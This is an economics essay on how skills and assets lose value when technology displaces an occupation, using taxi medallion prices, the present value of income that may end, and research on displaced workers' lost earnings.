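# Stranded skills and assets when AI displaces an occupation quickly

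## What it means for skills and assets to be stranded

A skill or an asset is stranded when it loses much of its value before its holder has recovered the cost, because the work it was used for has disappeared. Such losses date back at least to the early factories. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson give the example of British handloom weavers, artisans with years of practice whose trade the factories quickly destroyed after 1815.

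A New York taxi medallion is a transferable permit to operate a cab, and the city issues a limited number of them. Owners often bought medallions with large loans that they expected to repay from fares. Ride-hailing apps then put cars without medallions on the same streets, and the price of a medallion collapsed.

In 1920, telephone operators in American cities connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. It was one of the most common jobs open to women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed dial equipment in over half of the national network, and callers made their own connections (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024).

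Dockers in the Port of London in the early 1960s knew how to load and unload loose cargo from a ship's hold. Containers arrived suddenly at the end of the decade and required far fewer workers. According to LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017), traffic moved to deep-water ports better suited to containers.

Each time a cheaper method arrived, and something that a person had bought or learned for the old method lost value.

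### Skills, permits and lost jobs

Human capital means the skills and experience that raise a person's earnings, treated as an investment. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general from specific training. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. For example, a machinist trained by the army is also useful to a steel mill. Specific training raises productivity mainly in the firm that provides it. This distinction largely determines who pays. If a firm paid for general training, rivals would hire its trained workers away, so trainees bear the cost, usually through lower wages while they learn. Firm and worker tend to share the cost of specific training, since each loses money if the other ends the employment.

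Most of what a taxi driver or a bookkeeper knows is useful to many employers, but only within one line of work. This occupation-specific skill seems to be a large part of human capital. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation go with wages 12 to 20 per cent higher, other things equal, and that years with a particular employer or industry matter little once occupational experience is accounted for. By Becker's reasoning, such skill is general because many firms want it, so the worker has paid for most of it. When the whole occupation shrinks, most of the investment at risk is therefore the worker's. Telephone operators were a partial exception. AT&T's companies were usually the only telephone service in a city, so hardly any other employer could use an operator's skills, and by the same reasoning the company would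 have paid more of the training cost.

Scarcity rent is income above what competition would allow, earned because entry to an occupation is restricted. It has little to do with skill, but in practice it is hard to separate from a return on skill. The National Academies, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), point out that expertise earns a premium only if most people lack it, and that they may lack it because it takes years to learn or because the law limits how many may qualify. Both apply to London's cabbies, who must memorise the city's streets to get a licence. When Uber entered the market, their earnings dropped by about 10 per cent, although their number has not fallen. The Academies attribute the drop to phone apps that gave everybody the cabbies' knowledge of the streets. But Uber also brought in drivers who had never sat the cabbies' exam, so some of the lost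 income was probably rent.

Displacement is the loss of a job because the work has gone, not because of anything the worker did. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. By that definition, 3.3 million Americans were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years. The count includes job losses from every cause, not just technology, and it does not measure stranding. A bookkeeper whose firm closes and who starts at another firm a month later on the same pay has been displaced but has no stranded skills or assets. The London cabbie, by contrast, kept the job but lost part of a skill's value.

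Incumbents are the people already in an occupation when the technology arrives, and entrants are those who would have joined it later. Entrants have not yet trained for the occupation and can train for a different one, which is why women already working as telephone operators fared worse than entrants.

### What an income that may end is worth

A permit or a skill is worth the present value of the income it brings, meaning what that future income is worth today after discounting. For an income that might one day stop altogether, the standard formula is:

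**value = yearly income / (discount rate + yearly chance of ending − growth rate)**

For a permit, the yearly income is what the owner keeps after running costs and a fair wage for the driving. For a skill, it is only the extra pay over the worker's next-best job, since the worker can still earn the rest. The discount rate is the yearly return the holder could get by investing the money elsewhere. Becker's rate for training adds a premium for risk and another for illiquidity, since a worker can't resell a skill. The yearly chance of ending is the probability that the income stops for good in a given year, and the growth rate is how fast the income rises while it lasts.

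The terms combine by simple addition because each does the same kind of thing to a future payment. Discounting shrinks it by a few per cent for every year of waiting, the chance that it never arrives shrinks it by a few more, and growth pushes the other way. The payments therefore dwindle at one steady net rate, and a stream that dwindles at a steady rate adds up to the yearly payment divided by that rate. (This is exact for income that flows continuously and close enough for yearly payments. It fails if growth matches or exceeds the other two terms together.)

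A permit's value is very sensitive to what buyers expect, as a hypothetical example shows. If a permit brings in $20,000 a year, with a discount rate of 6 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of the income ending, it is worth 20,000 / 0.04, or $500,000. If buyers come to expect growth of 4 per cent, the value doubles to $1 million. If they instead see a 1 per cent yearly chance that the income ends, the value falls to $400,000, and a 6 per cent chance lowers it to $200,000. The owner still earns $20,000 a year in each case, so the permit can lose more than half its value before any passengers switch to an app.

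The formula needs one adjustment for skills, because people retire. If *k* is the formula's denominator and *T* is the number of working years left, a skill's value is the formula's result multiplied by (1 − e^(−*kT*)). With the same 6 and 2 per cent, a skill that pays a premium of $8,000 a year is worth about $140,000 to someone with 30 working years left and about $66,000 to someone with ten. If there is also a 6 per cent yearly chance that the occupation disappears, the values drop to about $76,000 and $51,000. The younger worker loses far more by this measure, but the formula leaves out that the older worker has less time to recoup the cost of learning a new skill.

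Whether a loss counts as stranding also depends on how much of the investment the holder has already recovered. If training cost $60,000, a wage premium of $8,000 a year takes seven and a half years to repay it, even ignoring interest. A worker whose occupation vanishes after five years has $20,000 stranded. A docker with 25 years of experience when containers arrived had long since recovered the cost of learning the work, but still lost the wage premium.

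### Transfers and social losses

Suppose the city's cap on cabs lets each permit holder collect $20,000 a year in scarcity rent, which passengers pay through higher fares. When the cap stops working, the owner loses that money and passengers keep it. This is a transfer, so the country as a whole is no poorer. If anything, it gains slightly, because people who could not afford the old fares now ride.

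A worker's case is different. Suppose a skilled clerk costs $50,000 a year and could earn $35,000 in the next-best job, and a machine does the clerk's work for $30,000. Customers (or the firm's owners, if the firm keeps the saving) gain $20,000 a year. If the clerk moves straight to the other job, the clerk loses $15,000 a year and society gains $5,000. But if the clerk spends a year out of work first, society loses $35,000 worth of output, with no matching gain to anyone else. At $5,000 a year, it takes seven years to make up that loss. If the machine arrives before the clerk has used the skill long enough to justify learning it, part of the money spent on training is also wasted, and retraining costs more again.

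*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) builds a model of AI adoption on this separation. The model's social costs are the earnings workers forgo while they search and retrain, plus the output lost when some of them leave the labour force for good, minus the value of their free time. Public benefits cancel out, since the taxpayer loses what the worker receives. The model counts only the productive capacity that a worker can carry into a new job, so its cost figures omit much of the loss on stranded skills, namely the job- and industry-specific skill lost at displacement. Levy Yeyati notes that, before discounting, this loss may be the same whether adoption is fast or slow, but its discounted value may differ.

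The case for compensation depends on whether stranding causes a social loss or only a private one. Taxpayers may themselves gain from reducing a social loss. A programme that gets a clerk back to work three months sooner yields three months of extra output and may pay for itself. Paying a permit owner for lost rent only moves money from taxpayers to the owner, so the argument has to rest on fairness, for instance that the city created the permit, enforced the cap and let people borrow against it.

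The objection that permit owners were living off overcharged passengers doesn't apply to many of them. Whoever got the permit cheaply and sold it for $500,000 collected the whole future rent, while the buyer earned no more than an ordinary return on the purchase price and bore the loss when the price fell. A better objection, which follows from the formula, is that someone who paid $200,000 because buyers already expected a 6 per cent yearly chance of the rent ending got a discount for that risk, so compensation at the old $500,000 would pay for it twice. How much compensation is owed depends a good deal on when the owner bought and what buyers could have known.

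### Why a skill is harder to spread than a share

A shareholder worried about one company can sell the stock or diversify, but a worker generally cannot do either with a skill. A translator cannot sell 20 years of future translating, and a skill makes poor collateral because a lender cannot repossess it. Learning several trades to spread the risk mostly fails too, since half-learning two usually pays worse than mastering one.

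Autor and Thompson note that labour income is the main asset of most working-age people. Other assets often lose value when that income falls. The price of a docker's house near the port would tend to rise and fall with the port's business. A cab driver who owns the permit, or medallion, has labour, savings and debt all tied to one trade, and the debt stays the same when the medallion loses value. Someone who still owes the $400,000 they borrowed towards a $500,000 medallion now worth $200,000 would have $200,000 of debt left after selling it.

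Private insurance against skills losing their value is scarce for three reasons. The people most eager to buy it would be those who already suspect that their job will disappear. An insurer cannot easily tell whether a worker earns less because their skill has lost value or because they have stopped looking hard for good pay. And when a technology displaces an occupation, everybody in it claims at once.

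Moving to another occupation typically recovers only a small part of a displaced worker's lost wages. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers in affected occupations win back about 20 per cent of their wage loss from earlier automation, and about 25 per cent of their loss from AI, by switching to better-off occupations. These are model-based averages, and some workers will do far better. The figure for automation is low partly because the jobs a worker could most easily move into tend to be exposed to the same machines. The study calculates that this overlap reduces the scope for moving by about 35 per cent.

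Autor and Thompson suggest giving people a stake in capital as a hedge, so that they own part of the machines that replace them. This is sound, since the shares should gain value when the skill loses it. But it would come too late for most current workers. By Autor and Thompson's own account, even a scheme that started now with recent and future births would take decades to spread ownership widely.

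### How researchers separate the technology from everything else

Ten years after a machine arrives, some of the people it affected will be out of work or on lower pay, but some of them would have been anyway. Many young women in the 1920s left paid work as they grew older, so counting all the former telephone operators who had stopped working would overstate the effect of dial telephones. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the machine, and the evidence in later sections relies mostly on two ways of doing this.

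A matched comparison pairs each affected worker with an unaffected one who had the same recorded characteristics beforehand. Feigenbaum and Gross took telephone operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and compared them with working women of the same age, race, birthplace, marital status, number of children and neighbourhood, some in cities that switched to dial and some in cities that did not. They then looked the women up in the next census, ten years later, using family-tree records from a genealogy website because women changed their names at marriage. Matching can't account for differences the records don't show, such as whether operators were more ambitious than typists of the same age and neighbourhood.

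Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes over time in an affected group with changes in a control group. If average pay falls from 100 to 90 in a town that gets a machine, and from 95 to 92 in a similar town without it, the estimated effect of the machine is a loss of 7. The towns can start at different pay levels, but the method assumes that pay in both would have changed by the same amount without the machine. Researchers can't check this assumption, known as parallel trends, directly, but they can check whether the two places were moving together beforehand. Feigenbaum and Gross did so for their question about entrants, and found that in the decades before the switch, young women's employment, marriage and schooling followed similar paths in similar-sized cities with and without dial.

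Studies of job loss can understate lost pay when they compare displaced workers with others in the same occupation. Controlling for occupation makes some sense because pay follows different paths in different occupations, but losing a job often pushes people into a different, worse-paid one. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) treats occupation as a control that the job loss itself can change. If a former machinist who now stocks shelves is compared with other shelf-stackers, the pay looks normal, and the estimate misses the drop in pay from machinist to shelf-stacker.

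## How taxi medallions rose past a million dollars and collapsed

Taxi medallions are easier to study than most stranded assets, or skills such as a telephone operator's, because New York records what each medallion sells for. The price passed $1 million around 2013 and is now about a tenth of that. The records don't show why it fell. Ride-hailing apps spread through the city while lenders were making very large loans to medallion buyers, and people in the trade have blamed both.

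### How a ten-dollar permit became valuable

At least 16,900 cabs operated in New York in the 1930s, and their drivers earned little. In 1937 the city capped the number of licences at 13,595 and let holders sell them, according to the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020). Owners let some licences lapse, and the number stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until 1996.

Medallions originally cost $10, Rosenthal (2019) found in a New York Times investigation of the trade. New York's economy grew but the number of cabs didn't, so a cab came to earn more than the cost of running it and paying a driver. This surplus is a scarcity rent, and buyers bid the price of a medallion up towards the present value of that rent. Medallions averaged $2,500 just after the Second World War, reached $100,000 in 1985 and sold for over $200,000 in 1997.

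Most economists have treated this as a windfall for the first owners. Gallick and Sisk (1984), in *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation*, offered a more favorable explanation. Fixed fares save passengers from haggling with each cab, but they also tempt drivers to refuse unprofitable trips or take strangers on longer routes than necessary. Gallick and Sisk saw limits on entry as a way to police drivers. If they were right, part of a medallion's price paid for honest service. An app that quotes the fare in advance removes much of that problem without limiting the number of cabs, so ride-hailing weakened this justification too.

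### What a buyer was paying for

Suppose a medallion brings in $50,000 a year after running costs and a fair wage for the driving, and buyers discount future income at 8 per cent. The table shows the medallion's value under four sets of expectations, using the formula for an income that may end. The last column shows what is left for an owner who put 10 per cent down and borrowed $900,000.

| What buyers expect | Calculation | Medallion's value | Value minus the loan |
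|---|---|---|---|
| Rent grows 3% a year | 50,000 / 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| No growth | 50,000 / 0.08 | $625,000 | −$275,000 |
| Rent halves, no growth | 25,000 / 0.08 | $312,500 | −$587,500 |
| Rent halves, no growth, 10% yearly chance that it ends | 25,000 / 0.18 | about $139,000 | about −$761,000 |

If buyers stop expecting growth, that alone lowers the medallion's value to $625,000. The owner loses the whole $100,000 down payment well before that, when the value falls 10 per cent to $900,000, the size of the loan. By the formula, that happens if buyers lower their growth forecast from 3 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

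Repaying the loan is a strain even if the price holds. At 4 per cent interest over 30 years, a $900,000 loan costs about $4,300 a month, or $51,600 a year, which is more than the whole rent. The buyer has to make up the difference from the driving wage and wait for the rent to grow.

The actual loans were more fragile than this. The Task Force looked at about 400 of them from court cases. Interest was typically 3 to 4 per cent, and lenders set the monthly payments as if the borrower had 25 to 30 years to repay, but the whole remaining balance fell due after three or four years in one "balloon" payment. The buyer in the example would still owe about $850,000 after three years. While prices were rising, lenders wrote a new loan. If the medallion is worth $625,000 when the balloon payment falls due, few lenders will do that, and the owner defaults without ever having missed a monthly payment.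 Some loans were interest-only, so the balance never shrank.

Many owners who had bought cheaply decades earlier were also exposed to the collapse because they had borrowed against the rising price. In a survey by the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), 85 per cent of 457 owner-drivers had done so, most often to buy a home or a car. Those who bought homes had turned some of their scarcity rent into property before the price fell.

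### How much of the fall was due to ride-hailing

Medallion prices in New York kept rising for at least two years after Uber entered the city in May 2011. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, the economist Bagchi studied sales in New York from May 2009 to December 2016 and in Chicago from 2007 to 2016. Many recorded transfers were not real sales, since relatives often passed medallions to each other for $0 or $1. After removing these, along with share deals and medallions restricted to special vehicles in New York, Bagchi had 1,078 sales there and 3,278 in Chicago.

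New York had two kinds of medallion. The owner of an independent medallion could hold only one and had to drive the cab for a minimum number of shifts, while fleets held corporate medallions in groups and leased out the cars. The median price of an independent medallion fell from $1 million at its peak to $525,000 at the end of 2016, and the median price of a corporate medallion fell from $1.2 million to about $625,000. Chicago's average price fell from about $357,000 in 2013 to $60,000 in 2016.

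Bagchi then looked at what else moved with the price from month to month. For New York, these were the fares that cabs collected, the interest rate on medallion loans, taxi drivers' wages and the number of Google searches for "Uber" in the city. The searches stood in for Uber's popularity because, for most of the period, the company didn't have to publish its passenger numbers. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, New York's average search score rose from 9 in 2013 to 86 in 2016. Bagchi estimates that an increase of that size goes with a price about $275,000 lower for an independent medallion and $400,000 lower for a corporate one, or roughly two-thirds of the fall in each.

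The calculation already accounts for fares, so this loss comes on top of what the drop in current takings would explain. We would expect this if buyers were lowering their estimates of future earnings, as in the worked example.

Interest rates also mattered. A rise of about 0.8 percentage points is associated with a New York medallion price about $200,000 lower, so cheap credit probably helped prices rise. Interest rates can't explain Chicago's collapse, because the rate on medallion loans there fell slightly between 2013 and 2016. Growth in searches for Uber accounts for a fall of about $320,000 in Chicago, which is more than the price actually fell.

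These are correlations, and Bagchi had no comparable city without Uber to compare with New York. Searches for Uber rose steeply in the same years that lenders were pulling out of medallions, so the estimate of Uber's effect may include some of the lenders' effect. The Chicago prices also rest on very few sales. Buyers there bought 507 medallions in 2012 but only 12 in 2015.

*An economic analysis of the effect of Uber on taxi medallion values* (O'Donnell, 2017), a master's thesis from Montana State University, estimated greater damage. It put the taxi industry's losses in four cities at between $387 million in Philadelphia and $9.6 billion in New York, or about $700,000 for each of New York's 13,587 medallions. The New York figure seems too high for the period, because at Bagchi's prices the city's medallions lost roughly $7 billion in total, from all causes, between the peak and the end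 of 2016. It could still be right if prices would have kept rising without Uber, or if it includes losses besides the fall in medallion values.

Chicago's taxi revenues fell less than New York's, but its medallions lost a larger share of their value. Bagchi suggests that New York's medallions kept more of their value because the city's density makes it quick to hail a cab from the kerb, and only medallion cabs may pick up street hails in the busiest part of Manhattan.

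### The case against the lenders

Rosenthal put most of the blame elsewhere after interviewing 450 people and building a database of every New York medallion sale since 1995. Between 2002 and 2014, the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 to more than $1 million, although city records showed that drivers' incomes had barely changed.

By the formula, with constant income, the price can rise fivefold only if the denominator falls by four-fifths, say from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Lower interest rates would explain part of that fall. The rest had to come from buyers who expected the rent to grow, or from buyers and lenders who had stopped considering the rent.

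Rosenthal found evidence of lax lending and deliberate price inflation. The former finance chief of one credit union said that staff eventually stopped checking borrowers' incomes or credit scores. The federal regulator of credit unions had exempted medallion loans from its rule requiring 20 per cent down, and by 2013 many buyers were putting down nothing. Evgeny Freidman, who ran one of the biggest fleets, said he had deliberately overpaid at city auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already owned. At the peak, buyers typically earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to their lenders. Nearly all of the hundreds of industry veterans Rosenthal spoke to, including many lenders, said the market would have collapsed even without ride-hailing.

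Some fall in medallion prices was probably coming, because many owners could keep up their payments only by refinancing at a higher price, which works only while the price keeps rising. Some lenders said in their defense that nobody could have foreseen Uber, and they have a point. Bagchi notes that in June 2014, when investors valued Uber at $17 billion, a well-known commentator put it at $5.9 billion. Two years later investors valued it at $66 billion.

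The weaker part of the case is Rosenthal's comparison of a 90 per cent fall in medallion prices with a fall of only about 10 per cent in revenue per cab since 2011. Taxi revenue peaked in 2013, so measuring from 2011 hides some of the drop. The rent is also only what remains after costs, so it can fall by a larger percentage than revenue. If a cab takes $200,000 in fares and costs $150,000 to run and drive, a 10 per cent fall in fares with the same costs cuts the rent by 40 per cent, from $50,000 to $30,000. The city's yellow cab trips fell from about 485,000 a day in 2014 to 296,000 in early 2018.

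The current price is a better test of whether loose lending explains the whole collapse. If it did, New York medallions should have fallen back to about their pre-boom price, which was $200,000 in 2002. They now sell for around half that, before adjusting for inflation, even though the market has had twelve years to recover. Chicago medallions also fell below their pre-boom price. They sold for under $50,000 in 2006, before New York investors drove prices up, and were worth $30,000 or less by 2019. Prices can fall too far for a while when a market loses its lenders, but probably not for this long.

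Loose lending therefore seems to explain most of the climb to $1 million and nearly all of the debt. Ride-hailing better explains why the price fell below its starting point and stayed there. Nobody has a reliable way to separate their effects on the crash of 2014 to 2016, and the effects may not be separable. A price that depends on expected growth will fall when anything ends that expectation, and Uber could easily have ended it.

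### What the city's auctions and advertising added

New York City also sold medallions itself, issuing 1,850 new ones in 21 auctions between 1996 and 2014. Bidders sent in sealed offers above a minimum, which officials typically set from recent private sales, so each rise in private prices raised the minimum for the next auction. From 2002 to 2014 the city made more than $855 million from the auctions and a tax on private sales.

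Before the 2004 auctions, the TLC ran television, radio and print advertisements. In its newsletter, it called medallions "a solid investment with steady growth" and suggested that one could help pay for college or retirement. A pamphlet for the February 2014 auction had a graph of past prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", with a disclaimer on the following page. Seven former TLC employees told Rosenthal they had complained about the advertising. A commission analyst had warned in an internal report that medallions were selling for more than they were worth.

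Past medallion prices were a poor guide to future ones. AutoMarketplace (2025) reported in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* that Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, used medallions in 2025 to illustrate what AI might do to other industries. By his account, they gained roughly 10 per cent a year for 66 years, then lost more than 80 per cent within a few years.

The city's February 2014 medallion auction drew 297 bids, and the winners paid between $805,000 and $965,000. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) reports that one driver, who bought with a partner for $910,013, told the New York Post that the medallion would finance his retirement. By 2019, 40 per cent of the buyers at that auction had filed for bankruptcy.

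The advertising probably raised prices less than the lending did. The city held no auctions from 2009 to 2012, yet over roughly those years the price of a pair of corporate medallions rose from about $1.5 million to $2.25 million. The auctions mostly brought in new buyers shortly before prices collapsed. That matters for compensation, because the city had told those buyers that medallions were safe and had taken their money.

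### Who lost

Owner-drivers who bought late lost the most. In 2014, Mohammed Hoque, a driver from Bangladesh who made about $30,000 that year, agreed to buy a medallion for $1 million, or $1.7 million with fees and interest. By early 2019 he had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000. More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by then, and most had to give up their medallions. In the TLC's survey, taken before the city arranged any debt relief, the median owner-driver owed about $499,000 at a time when medallions sold for around $200,000. Eight New York drivers are known to have killed themselves in 2018, three of them medallion owners with overwhelming loans.

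Fleet owners' results depended on when they sold. Rosenthal found that one New York investor's companies paid $30 million for Chicago medallions and eventually got $185 million for them. Demetrios Manolitsis, a Chicago cab driver who had owned one extra medallion as an investment, borrowed to buy 15 more near the price peak and was close to losing everything in 2019.

Lenders lost whatever they couldn't recover from their borrowers. Some had made borrowers sign a confession of judgment, which let the lender win a court order without giving the borrower notice or a chance to reply, and then take money from the borrower's bank account. Three credit unions that had specialised in medallions, holding about $1 billion of these loans between them, still became insolvent. Their failure cost the national insurance fund for credit unions an estimated $765.5 million, so some of the loss fell on credit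 unions across the country that had never lent to a cab driver, and on their members. Other lenders had got out early. Medallion Financial, the best-known of them, had been cutting its medallion loans for years while its president praised medallions on television.

Drivers who leased their cabs did not own medallions. The owners had always collected the scarcity rent, while leaseholders earned something close to an ordinary driving wage. Bagchi cites a 2016 study by Cramer that found no evidence that Uber had raised or lowered taxi drivers' pay. Leaseholders could also use the same skills to drive for an app, and New York made this easier in 2016 by creating a single licence for both kinds of work. Their driving skills were not stranded, except for whatever knowing the streets had been worth.

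Leasing a cab is still a hard way to make a living. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) cites a TLC report that yellow cab drivers earn an average of $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax. Most of the city's roughly 13,000 yellow cab drivers lease, and their weekly payments have risen 32 per cent since 2022. At least four drivers died on the job in the summer of 2026. *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026) reported that one of them, Babacar Dem, had been trying to buy his cab through weekly payments of at least $800 and had fallen about $3,800 behind. Ride-hailing is only part of the reason drivers struggle. The TLC, which sets yellow cab fares, has also raised them only once in the last 14 years.

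### Who gained

Passengers gained the most. Bagchi cites an estimate that Uber was worth about $6.8 billion to American riders beyond what they paid. They also found it easier to get a car in the rain. By early 2018 the apps were carrying 600,000 trips a day in New York, while yellow cabs had lost about 189,000 a day since 2014, so most app trips did not come from yellow cabs, though some came from other car services. Part of what riders gained was the rent that medallion owners lost, and part came from investors, who covered the companies' losses while they competed for customers.

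The gain to new drivers is harder to estimate. New York has about 87,000 Uber and Lyft drivers, and the November 2026 TLC report found that they earn up to $54,000 a year before tax and get about $6,000 less in tips than yellow cab drivers. TLC (2026) puts their median gross earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week. But a driver gains only the difference between these earnings and what the next-best job would pay, and as long as almost anyone could join, newcomers would have kept that difference small. The city stopped issuing most new licences for these cars in 2018, which made them a little scarce again.

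### What a medallion is worth now

New York medallion prices have stayed within a fairly narrow range for some time. In February 2025 the taxi commissioner told the city council that medallions were selling for $90,000 to $200,000 and that transfers had risen from 777 in 2023 to 1,003 in 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025). The trade publication AutoMarketplace reported a price of $115,000 that October. The latest figure, from October 2026, is around $100,000 (Nessen and Khalifeh, *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare*, 2026). The hedge fund Marblegate owns more than 2,000 medallions, about 15 per cent of the total. Philadelphia medallions peaked at $550,000. In September 2025 they were selling for $15,000 each, according to the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September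 2025* (2025).

AutoMarketplace counted 2,971 New York medallions in storage, more than a fifth of the total. A court order on wheelchair access is part of the reason, since owners must put stored medallions on accessible vehicles before using them again.

At an 8 per cent discount rate with no growth, a medallion price of $100,000 implies a rent of $8,000 a year if buyers expect the rent to last for ever, or $18,000 if they see a 10 per cent chance each year of it ending. Buyers now have to consider that chance, because driverless taxis could take the remaining street trade too.

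## What workers lose when their occupation shrinks

Economists have to infer how much value a skill has lost from what workers earn after their work disappears, because a skill has no sale price as a taxi medallion does.

Workers lose income while they look for another job, and they often earn less once they find one. Some stop working for good, as a number of telephone operators did after dial service arrived. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) that 66.1 per cent of the Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 had work again in January 2026, while 17.0 per cent of the men and 14.3 per cent of the women had left the labour force. The rest, a little under a fifth, were still looking. These shares are only a rough guide, because some of these people had lost their jobs only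 weeks before the survey and some who have left the labour force will come back.

### Adding up lost earnings

A worker who loses a $60,000 job and soon finds another that pays 20 per cent less earns $12,000 less a year. Over 20 years, at a discount rate of 4 per cent, the present value of the loss is 12,000 × (1 − 1.04^−20) / 0.04, or about $163,000.

| What happens after the $60,000 job ends | Calculation | Present value of the loss |
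|---|---|---|
| 20% lower pay for 20 years | 12,000 × 13.59 | $163,000 |
| A year without work, then 20% lower pay for 19 years | 163,000 + 48,000 / 1.04 | $209,000 |
| 20% lower pay at first, with the gap closing evenly over ten years | 12,000, then 10,800, then 9,600 and so on, each discounted | $57,000 |
| No more work, for someone five years from retirement | 60,000 × 4.45 | $267,000 |

These figures leave out taxes, benefits, pay rises and the value of the worker's free time. Even so, they show why researchers care so much about whether pay recovers, because a pay gap that closes within ten years costs the worker about a third as much as one that lasts for 20.

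The older worker in the last row would have lost only about $53,000 by taking a job that paid 20 per cent less. Most of the $267,000 comes from never working again, so a study that follows only people with jobs will miss the largest losses.

### What people lost in mass layoffs

The best-known measurement, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), used Pennsylvania's payroll tax records to follow people's earnings every quarter from 1974 to 1986. The sample was workers born between 1930 and 1959 who had been with the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their employer between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 stayed.

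The records don't show why workers left. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals, the economists looked at firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 per cent below its late-1970s peak, reasoning that most people who left such a firm had little choice. They then estimated the losses by difference-in-differences, with workers who stayed as the control group.

Six years after leaving, these workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected (in 1987 dollars), a loss equal to 25 per cent of their old pay. The gap hardly narrowed after the third year. In the example above, a permanent 25 per cent cut would cost about $204,000. People who left firms that weren't shrinking caught up within three to five years.

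Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoffs, as firms in trouble sent more people home temporarily. By the last quarter before the layoffs, earnings were $1,000 below the expected level. A researcher who used the final year's pay as the baseline would have underestimated the loss by almost 50 per cent.

Jacobson and colleagues included only workers who earned some wages in every calendar year. Their estimated 25 per cent loss in earnings therefore reflects lower pay and short spells without work, but leaves out almost everyone who stopped working. About 20 per cent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned a wage in Pennsylvania again, although some had retired, moved to another state or started a business.

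Workers who lose their jobs when unemployment is high tend to lose more in earnings. In Pennsylvania, displaced workers around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 per cent in 1982 and 1983, lost about $700 a quarter more than those around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 per cent. Yet the average long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller if the whole state's job market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) cites research by Davis and von Wachter, which found that men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was above 8 per cent had earnings losses twice as large as men who lost theirs when it was below 6 per cent.

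### How much of the loss is lost skill

Manufacturing workers in the Pennsylvania study who found their next job outside manufacturing earned 38 per cent less than expected. Those who stayed in manufacturing lost 18 to 20 per cent, and returning to the same narrow industry made no real difference. *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (Neal, 1995) also found, using national surveys of displaced workers, that people who changed industry lost more pay than similar people who didn't.

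Industry is only a rough proxy for the work a person does. The Pennsylvania records did not include occupations, so a steel-mill foreman who became a labourer at another mill would count as having stayed in the same industry. Kambourov and Manovskii found that pay rises far more with years in an occupation than with years in an industry, which suggests that much of what looked like industry skill was occupational. Bana similarly concluded that displaced workers' difficulties were tied more closely to their skills than to the goods or services they had been producing.

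Lost skills don't explain all of the loss. Someone who earned extra for long service, or who worked at an unusually well-paying firm, loses that extra pay on leaving even if every local employer wants the same skills. Jacobson and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explanations was right, and attributed much of the loss to an "unidentified attribute of the employment relationship".

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimated that technology accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used nearly all online job advertisements to track how employers' requirements for computer and software skills had grown in each occupation. As they explain in a plain-language summary of the same title, they then compared this growth, from 2007 to 2017, with the change in pay of people who had lost jobs in each occupation. People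 from the occupations where software requirements grew fastest lost the most pay, because they switched to other work.

A drafter who has drawn by hand for 20 years might lose their job when the firm closes and find that every new drafting job requires design software. They might then take a lower-paid job that still uses their old skills. If Braxton and Taska's 45 percent share applied to the $12,000 yearly loss in the example, changed requirements would explain $5,400 of it. But the estimate compares occupations, and those with fast-changing software may differ in other ways that affect pay.

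*This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024), a preliminary draft, studies the same problem in Germany and covers far more than software. German surveys had asked workers about their main activity every few years since 1973. Ivanov used the answers to calculate how much each occupation's mix of tasks had changed between the year a person entered it and the year before that person's plant closed. People whose occupations had changed most lost up to 90 per cent more than similar workers whose occupations had stayed the same. They also spent longer unemployed and switched occupation more often, but those who returned to their old occupation had no extra losses.

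Ivanov's result implies that a skill can lose its market value years before the worker notices, because an employer who still uses the old methods keeps paying for it. If so, part of the loss that workers discover when the plant closes and lays them off had already happened.

### Why a slow decline costs much less

People who lose their jobs face a 25 per cent loss, but most people in a shrinking occupation don't lose their jobs. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, measured the average loss for everyone in the occupation, including those who kept their jobs or left early.

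Edin and colleagues compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of an American government handbook of jobs, and counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than 25 per cent. The handbook's categories were fine enough to separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. They then matched these occupations to Swedish records and followed 877,324 people who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Swedish employment in the declining occupations fell by about a fifth to a third relative to other occupations.

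Over 28 years, people who had started in a declining occupation earned about 5 per cent less in total than others of the same age, sex, schooling, pay and county. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 per cent less. On a $60,000 salary, those gaps would come to roughly $34,000 to $84,000 before discounting. These workers also spent two to six months less in work over the period.

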